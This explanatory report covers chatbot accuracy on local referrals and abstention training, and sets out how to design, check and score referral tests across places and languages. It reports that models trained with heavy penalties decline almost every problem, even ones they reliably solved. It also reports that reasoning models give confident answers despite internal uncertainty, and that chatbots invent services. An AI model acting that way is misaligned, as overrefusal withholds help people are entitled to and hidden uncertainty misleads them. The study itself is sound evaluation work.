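The training contained no examples of declining to answer. It taught the model to prefer true statements about places, which could reduce invented referrals, but more than half of its responses still did not give the correct answer. A developer also could not easily use this method for phone numbers, because they change and the model would need retraining to keep up.

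### Why "Cannot Determine" lowered a model's rank

When Wang and colleagues added the "Cannot Determine" option, models that often chose it fell in the ranking. The benchmark measures accuracy, and one of the other options is always correct, so choosing "Cannot Determine" scores nothing. A model that guesses can therefore rank above one that knows just as much but declines to answer, as with the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

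Qwen2.5-7B scored 39% on the original Beijing questions and 18% on the version with the extra option. Random guessing would have scored about 36% on the original questions, so many of the right answers the model lost may have been lucky guesses. Llama-3.1-8B seldom declined to answer and its score hardly changed, but it rose sharply in the ranking because other models' scores fell.

A lower rank can also reflect a real fault. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that overuses the option to abstain misses questions it could have answered. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from sensible caution, so a test of abstention has to report wrong answers and declined questions separately.

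### Rewards that penalise wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, software scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can build the threshold rule into the scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for declining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

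But the model may learn to decline everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school maths problems that it got right about 70% of the time. At this accuracy, answering every problem breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With penalties below that, the model declined 1% to 3% of problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, nearly the same as in the clinic example, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

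The threshold rule favors declining selectively over declining everything. Suppose a model always solves 60 problems in 100 and gets 10 of the other 40 right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the model scores 70 − 270 = −200 by answering them all, zero by declining them all, and 60 by answering only those it always solves. A chatbot that learned to decline everything would withhold a large hospital's well-known phone number as well as a village clinic's. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the practical challenge as making abstention selective.

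Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that a model that nearly always declines gets stuck, because it makes so few attempts that training gets almost no evidence that an attempt could succeed. In one of their tests, a program could solve a maze for a reward of 1 or go to an easily reached safe square for a smaller reward. When the smaller reward was 0.3 or more, a program trained with a standard method soon learned to always go to the safe square.

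Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − *w*) log *P*(success) + *w* log *P*(no error)

where *w*, between 0 and 1, sets the level of caution. As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the first term keeps pushing the model to attempt problems. The second term pushes it to decline rather than make an error.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model without caution never declined, it solved about 21% of the problems, while the cautious one solved about 18% and declined about 73%. Roughly two-thirds of the cautious model's answers were therefore right. This is a very good trade, but a model can often tell from its own working that a maths solution has gone wrong, and it has no working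 to check when it gives a phone number.

### One model with several thresholds

A model trained with a fixed penalty learns only one level of caution, but a developer may want the same model to use a confidence threshold of 0.9 for phone numbers and 0.5 for restaurant suggestions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to follow a threshold stated in each request, using the same penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose.

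An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, and He and colleagues traced part of the failure to a common training step. This step compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures their spread. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, the right ones get 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9, because the division removes the information about the size of the penalty. He and colleagues left out the division and scaled down the very large penalties that come with high thresholds.

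Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 led the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, to decline about 49% of questions instead of about 19%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. These are averages over eight tests, and 81% is still below the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

The model did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. It got fewer than 5% right when it had to answer, and its accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 45 if all its answers had been wrong. A 30-billion-parameter version fell short by 37 points.

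This result matters more for referrals than the average over eight tests, because asking for a phone number also requires the model to recall a single fact. He and colleagues trained the model on maths problems and another set of questions, and the caution it learned from these carried over poorly. A developer would probably have to include contact details in the training and then test the model on clinics it had not seen.

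Developers can also have the model report a confidence score with each answer and use ordinary software to hide answers below a threshold. The threshold is then easy to change, but this method depends just as much on good confidence estimates. He and colleagues tested a model trained to report its confidence. On SimpleQA-Verified, it fell short by 40 points at the smaller size and 37 at the larger.

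### How well models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. For example, one question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Replies that count as abstention include "I don't know", a caveat, a correction of a false assumption and an answer to only part of the question.

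Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the versions they came from, and found that this training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal sign that a problem is unsolvable but do not state that it is.

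An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain when they should, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. Developers can add such an instruction to a chatbot without retraining it, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

The models in that study are now old, and most of its questions differ from a request for a phone number. Nobody could give the dog's dose without knowing its weight, but the clinic's number exists, and the model may or may not have learned it. A model could be good at noticing when a question leaves out necessary information and still be bad at judging whether it has learned a fact.

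Newer models do not always decline to answer more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the newer model gave about one more wrong answer for each extra right one. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it would score clearly worse than Mythos 5. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

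A model can rank highly for factual accuracy and still often answer wrongly when it should decline. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which balances factual recall against invented facts, but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 10, while another answers 30 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines 65. If wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, the first model scores 30 and the second 25. But when the first model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 7% for the second. Someone asking for an obscure village clinic's phone number, which neither model is likely to know, would be safer with the second.

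### The cost of declining

So far, declining has scored zero, but it can do harm. A person who asks for a crisis line and reads "I don't know" may not ask again. If *v* is the value of the best reply that leaves out the uncertain detail, the model should give the detail only if

*q* > (*c* + *v*) / (*b* + *c*)

When declining does harm, *v* is negative and the threshold falls. With *b* = 1, *c* = 9 and *v* = −3, the threshold is 0.6. A model that is 70% confident should then give the number, because its expected score is −2, compared with −3 for declining.

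A wrong number may also do more harm in a crisis. If *c* rises to 29 while *v* stays at −3, the threshold is about 0.87, and the same model should decline instead of answering. Neither the harm from a wrong number nor the harm from declining has been measured well, so a developer can't decide which response is better by choosing figures that seem reasonable.

It is easier to improve what the model offers instead of a guess, which also gives the person some help. If that alternative is worth half as much as the right number, *v* is 0.5, and with *c* = 9 the threshold for guessing rises to 0.95.

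### Partial answers

Kalai and colleagues note that a model can express uncertainty by hedging, omitting details or asking questions, as well as by saying "I don't know". For referrals, omitting a doubtful detail is usually safer than hedging. A reply such as "The number may be 555-0142, but please check" still gives a possibly false number to someone who may be in too much of a hurry to check it.

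A model that is 97% confident that a clinic exists but only 30% confident of its phone number can name the clinic, leave out the number and tell the person to look for it on the clinic's website. This saves the person from searching for a suitable clinic, but the model should give the name only if its confidence that the clinic exists passes a separate threshold. If the model has made up the clinic, the person will still be misled until they look for the website and can't find it.

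When a person's location is unclear, the chatbot can ask for it. One question may be enough to choose between an American crisis line and a British one, and someone with a toothache can answer it in a few seconds. Someone in acute distress may leave before replying, so a chatbot that already has a likely country should give that country's crisis line first and ask for the location in the same message.

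The national helpline a model gives should come from a regularly checked directory. It is often less suitable than a local service, and it can't replace a dentist or a shelter with a free bed, but the person who answers may know the local services.

A chatbot with a search tool can also look up a detail when the model is uncertain. A lookup takes a few seconds, so the model can require very high confidence before giving a phone number from memory. It should decline to give the number only if the lookup also fails, and even then it can offer a partial answer.

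Graders need to give credit for replies that leave out details the model doesn't know, or training will discourage them. AbstentionBench counts a partial answer as abstention, but a test that only checks for the right phone number would give zero to a reply that offers a verified national line, one that says only "I don't know", and one that gives a stranger's number.

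## Measuring referral accuracy by country, town and language

A chatbot can have high average accuracy and still do badly in some places. In a hypothetical test, a chatbot gets 190 of 200 referrals right in country A (95%) and 28 of 40 right in country B (70%). Its pooled accuracy is 218 of 240, or 91%, although three in ten of its referrals in country B are false.

The pooled figure also depends on how many questions the testers asked in each country. If they had asked 40 questions in A and 200 in B, and each country's accuracy had stayed the same, the pooled figure would have been 74%. Testers should therefore report a separate result for each locale, the combination of place and language in which a person asks.

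### Differences between places

Wang and colleagues published GeoHaluBench, the benchmark they used to test DynamicKTO, in July 2025. They took its facts from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and Foursquare's open list of places. Each city has 2,100 multiple-choice questions about which places exist, how they relate to one another and what their attributes are. One question is which place is in Beijing, and the options are the Haidian Library, the Silver Spoon Cafe (which is made up) and "None of the other options".

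The Beijing test covered 20 models. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.50, compared with 0.36 for random guessing. Published results for five more cities cover seven of the models, and the table averages those seven.

| City | Average of seven models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46% | 34% |
| Sucre, Bolivia | 42% | 35% |
| Beijing | 42% | 36% |
| Kabul | 41% | 34% |
| Cairo | 40% | 37% |
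| London | 40% | 37% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about less documented regions. The averages for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre are below New York's, but none is below London's, and Sucre's matches Beijing's. One possible reason for Sucre's result is that its maps cover fewer places, mostly well-known ones, and a benchmark built from a map leaves out any clinic that nobody has mapped.

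These scores are a poor guide to how often chatbots give false referrals today, because the models are old and the questions do not cover phone numbers or opening hours. The multiple-choice format also includes the right answer among the options, so a guess succeeds about a third of the time. In response to an open request, a guessed phone number is almost never right. But the benchmark may ask about an obscure library, whereas someone who asks for any library in Beijing lets the model name a famous one.

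Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked open questions, such as who the best primary care doctor in Denver is, about the 100 largest metropolitan areas in the United States. They sent the same 2,010 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra through its API, first with web search off and then with it on, and looked up each recommended name in an official register.

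| Recommended names found in the register for that city | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Financial advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

With search off, the share of doctors found in the register fell from 16.3% in the largest third of areas to 9.5% in the smallest third. With search on, the share did not clearly differ between the two groups. But even the smallest of these areas has about 600,000 residents, so search may not work as well in a town of 6,000.

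Web search helped less in a study of restaurants. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for ten restaurants in each of 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. On average, 31% of the names matched no local restaurant. For GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the figure was 24%, and search reduced it significantly in only two of the five cities. Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer online reviews.

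Some of the unmatched restaurants may be real, because the main list of venues dates from 2024. Chen and colleagues counted each distinct name once, so a name that appeared in one answer counted as much as one that appeared in hundreds.

Ibrahim and Zaki's results for restaurants look much better. Even with search off, 96% of the distinct restaurants that GPT-5.6 Terra named were on Google Maps. The two studies used different models and matching methods, but differences in their questions probably explain part of the gap. Ibrahim and Zaki asked about whole cities, where a few famous restaurants are enough for a complete answer. A test with no questions about particular neighbourhoods would miss many of the errors that Chen and colleagues found.

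*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested street-level knowledge of West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. Its 82 questions covered such things as a gym's coordinates or the five supermarkets nearest to a school. GPT-6 Luna got 3.1% right from memory and 99.3% with map tools. The answer key came from the same map data as the tools, so the second figure measures how well the model used the map. If a supermarket had closed but was still on the map, naming it would have counted as right.

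In a preliminary test, two models generally made larger location errors in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. This fits the idea that models know less about smaller places, but each result is an average over only ten questions.

The most common kind of error can also vary. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) checked recommendations in two areas of Bali against a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars. Four AI systems with web search mentioned venues 12,439 times. Ten of these mentions used a name that was probably invented, and 93 were recommendations of places that had closed for good. About 12% of mentions remained unidentified, so more names may have been invented. The company that paid for the study has a commercial interest in the subject.

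### Differences between languages

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on which country various cities, landmarks, artists and festivals belong to, using about 800 questions in each of 13 languages. Every model made more errors when the question was not in the language associated with the country. The best model, Llama-3-70B, was wrong 2.4% of the time when language and country matched and 9.9% when they did not. For Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, the figures were 10.0% and 45.8%.

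Using the local language helped some people more than others. Averaged over all the models, the error rate for matching questions was 3.8% in English, Chinese, French and Japanese, which have a lot of training text. It was 29.5% in a group of languages with much less, including Nepali, Swahili and Thai.

A model can also misread a name written in another script. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi, it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. The same could happen with the name of a street or clinic.

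Those models are now old, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not test any commercial ones. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, in 91 languages. It also included an English translation of every question. The table shows accuracy on questions about local matters that English-language sources rarely cover, such as folk practices and local historical figures.

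| Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 35.4% |

On questions about particular regions, all four commercial models did better in the original language, while most of the open models did better in English. The translations may explain part of the commercial models' lower scores in English, because GPT-5.5 produced them without a full human check, and a badly translated local term would make the English question harder.

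*The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates two effects that can cancel out. Models are generally more proficient in English, but nearly all those tested had better access to local knowledge in the local language. Comparing only overall scores may therefore show no difference between the languages even when both effects are large.

Results for a language can also hide differences between countries that share it. Romanou and colleagues found that asking in Spanish rather than English helped more than average with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average with those about Panama and Uruguay. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. Switching languages would not help people there if the models lack the information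 altogether.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best model overall, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of them. A developer who chooses a model for a Welsh advice service should still look at its results in Welsh.

The language of a question may also affect which country's services a model recommends. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models use different cultural information when the same question is asked in another language. A Polish speaker in Leeds who asks in Polish for a dentist might therefore be referred to one in Poland. To detect this, testers have to vary place and language separately, for example by asking about Leeds and Kraków in both English and Polish.

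The closest evidence on practical questions comes from American elections. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports that models in 2024 gave inaccurate answers to 52% of Spanish queries and 43% of English ones. The test used only 25 questions, so part of that gap could be chance. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* also reports significant gaps between the two languages, in a much larger October 2026 study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products.

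### Choosing the questions

To test referrals, testers can draw places at random from a census, with a fixed number from each size band so that enough questions cover villages and small towns. They can draw services from official registers, such as those for clinics, care homes and charities. Registers are a better source than a web search, which misses services with little online presence, and models are also more likely to get those services wrong.

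Some questions should describe a need ("Where can I get a toothache treated on a Sunday?"). Others should name specific services, including obscure ones, and ask for their phone numbers, because a chatbot can answer the first kind of question with the best-known clinic in town. A few should ask for something the town lacks, such as a night shelter, to test whether the chatbot makes one up.

For each place, testers should ask in the main language and at least one minority language that people there speak. In Cardiff these might be English, Welsh and Polish. Native speakers should write the questions, since machine translation could add errors that real users would not make.

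ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of American elections, tested six models with 15 ordinary voter questions and five about disputed claims for each state, and compared answers in Spanish and English.

### Varying how the chatbot gets the question

Each question should go to the chatbot in several ways:

- **With and without the location.** When the question names the town, an answer for the wrong town is clearly the model's error. When it does not, the test shows whether the chatbot works out the location, asks for it or assumes the user is American.
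- **Through the consumer app and the API.** The tests of crisis referrals found that the same developer's models can behave differently in the two. Testers should use the app as an ordinary user would, with a new account, no saved history and an internet connection in the right country.
- **With search on and off.** This shows whether an error comes from the model's memory or from what it finds. Some apps don't let users turn search off, in which case only the API can show the difference.
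- **In several wordings.** Ibrahim and Zaki's open-weight model never refused one request for a list of names. It refused 64% to 84% of requests for personal advice about doctors and nursing homes.
- **More than once.** Pitenin measured the overlap between answers to the same query by dividing the venues they shared by all the venues in either. The average was between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on the AI system, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the next person will get.

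A test covering ten needs in 20 towns and two languages has 400 questions. Asking each question three times in every combination of location included or omitted and search on or off produces 4,800 answers per model. Ibrahim and Zaki paid about 8 cents per prompt with search and 1 cent without. At those prices, the answers would cost about $220. Checking the referrals would cost far more than collecting them, although testers need to check each distinct service only once.

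### Checking a referral

Testers can check each referral by asking five questions in order.

| Question | Where to look | Usual label if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the place or service exist? | Official register, then the provider's own website | Invented |
| Is it still open? | The most recent dated record | Outdated |
| Does it offer what the person needs? | The provider's description of its services | None of the five labels |
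| Does it serve this person? | Rules on area, age, income and documents | Out of area, if the reason is where they live |
| Does the contact reach it? | The number or address the provider publishes | Invented, outdated, misassigned or planted |

The first "no" makes a referral false, but testers should still check the contact. If a chatbot invents a clinic and gives it a real person's phone number, testers who stop at the first question would miss the harm to that person.

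A recommended name can match a register by chance. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b recommended doctors whose names matched the register for the right city 4% of the time. The prompts had asked for primary care doctors, but only 11.4% of the matched doctors worked in primary care, about the same as the 13.5% in the whole register. The model had apparently produced common names that some doctor happened to have.

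An unmatched referral may also still be real. Ibrahim and Zaki searched only the main city of each area, so a real doctor in a suburb counted as unmatched. Many of Pitenin's unmatched venues were real but appeared under a nickname, an old name or a different spelling. Correcting the matching errors reversed one of Pitenin's early findings, that a listing on Foursquare made an AI system more likely to recommend a venue. Testers should therefore check a random sample of both matches and non-matches by hand.

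Testers might also ask a second language model to check the answers. Aggarwal and colleagues found that one such grader relied on its own knowledge instead of the answer key. A grader that has memorised a clinic's old number could mark the new one wrong. Ordinary code can compare the digits more reliably, and a person can judge the rest.

### When to phone

Testers can skip the phone call if the number appears on both the provider's own website and a recently checked official record. They need to call when those sources disagree, when neither lists the number, or when only the staff know the answer, such as whether a dentist is taking new patients.

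An unlisted number may belong to a stranger. One tester should call it once, during the day, explain the mistake and record the result so that no colleague calls again. Published data should not include the number.

A test call to a crisis line could keep somebody in danger waiting, so testers should never pose as a person in crisis or dial an emergency number to see if it works. Instead, they can compare the number with the line's own website and a maintained directory. If doubts remain, they can send the organisation's office one e-mail listing every number and opening time they want to confirm. This is slower than calling, but the answer key for crisis lines must be right.

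### Scoring the answers

Evaluators should count correct, harmlessly wrong, harmfully wrong and withheld answers separately. The table shows hypothetical results for two chatbots, each given 100 requests.

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 72 |
| Harmlessly wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Harmfully wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Withheld | 3 | 23 |

X is more accurate than Y but gives eight times as many harmful answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a harmful one loses 9 points and any other scores 0, X gets 8 points and Y gets 63.

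Testers have to decide what counts as harmful before they see the answers, or they may judge a favourite chatbot more leniently. A disconnected phone number for a restaurant could count as harmless, but a crisis line in the wrong country, a missed legal deadline and a number that rings in a stranger's home should count as harmful.

The October election study made a similar distinction. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% contained errors serious enough to make someone, for example, miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. An earlier study also counted incomplete answers, and *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of answers in that study were incomplete or outdated.

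The 13.9% is also pooled across products. On voting questions, Claude's information was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Some withheld answers still help by linking to an official source, such as a state's election website. States United Democracy Center, which works with state officials on elections, studied nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that fewer than half directed voters to such a site. Testers should count withheld answers that include a link to an official source separately from a bare "I don't know". When the question leaves out the location, they should also count replies that ask where the person is separately.

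### How many answers are enough

A result from 40 answers is imprecise. Ibrahim and Zaki used the Wilson interval to show this kind of uncertainty. For an observed share *p* out of *n* answers, its limits are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy.

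In the invented example, country B's 28 right answers out of 40 give an interval from about 55% to 82%. Country A's 190 out of 200 give one from about 91% to 97%. The chatbot is therefore almost certainly less accurate in B, but its error rate there could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. With 160 answers and the same 70% accuracy, B's interval would narrow to between 62% and 77%.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which repeated questions are not. If the 40 answers came from ten questions asked four times each, a model that got a question wrong once would probably get it wrong again. A common correction divides the number of answers by

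1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four repeats and a *ρ* of 0.8, the 40 answers are worth only about 12, and B's interval widens to between 42% and 88%. New questions therefore add more information than extra repeats.

Answers about the same town can also be related. Ibrahim and Zaki allowed for this by resampling whole metropolitan areas instead of single recommendations. Some of the differences they found between large and small areas remained clear, but the fall in matches for doctors when GPT-5.6 Terra answered without search became marginal.

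When testers compare many towns, some will also look bad by chance. If a chatbot were 90% accurate in each of 100 towns and testers collected 40 independent answers from each, at least one town would probably score below 80%. Testers should ask a fresh set of questions for a town before they report that it gets unusually poor referrals.

A chatbot that makes no errors in a test of 300 independent referrals could still have an error rate near 1%. At a 1% error rate, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right. About 1,000 of every 100,000 people who asked it for a crisis line could then get a false referral.
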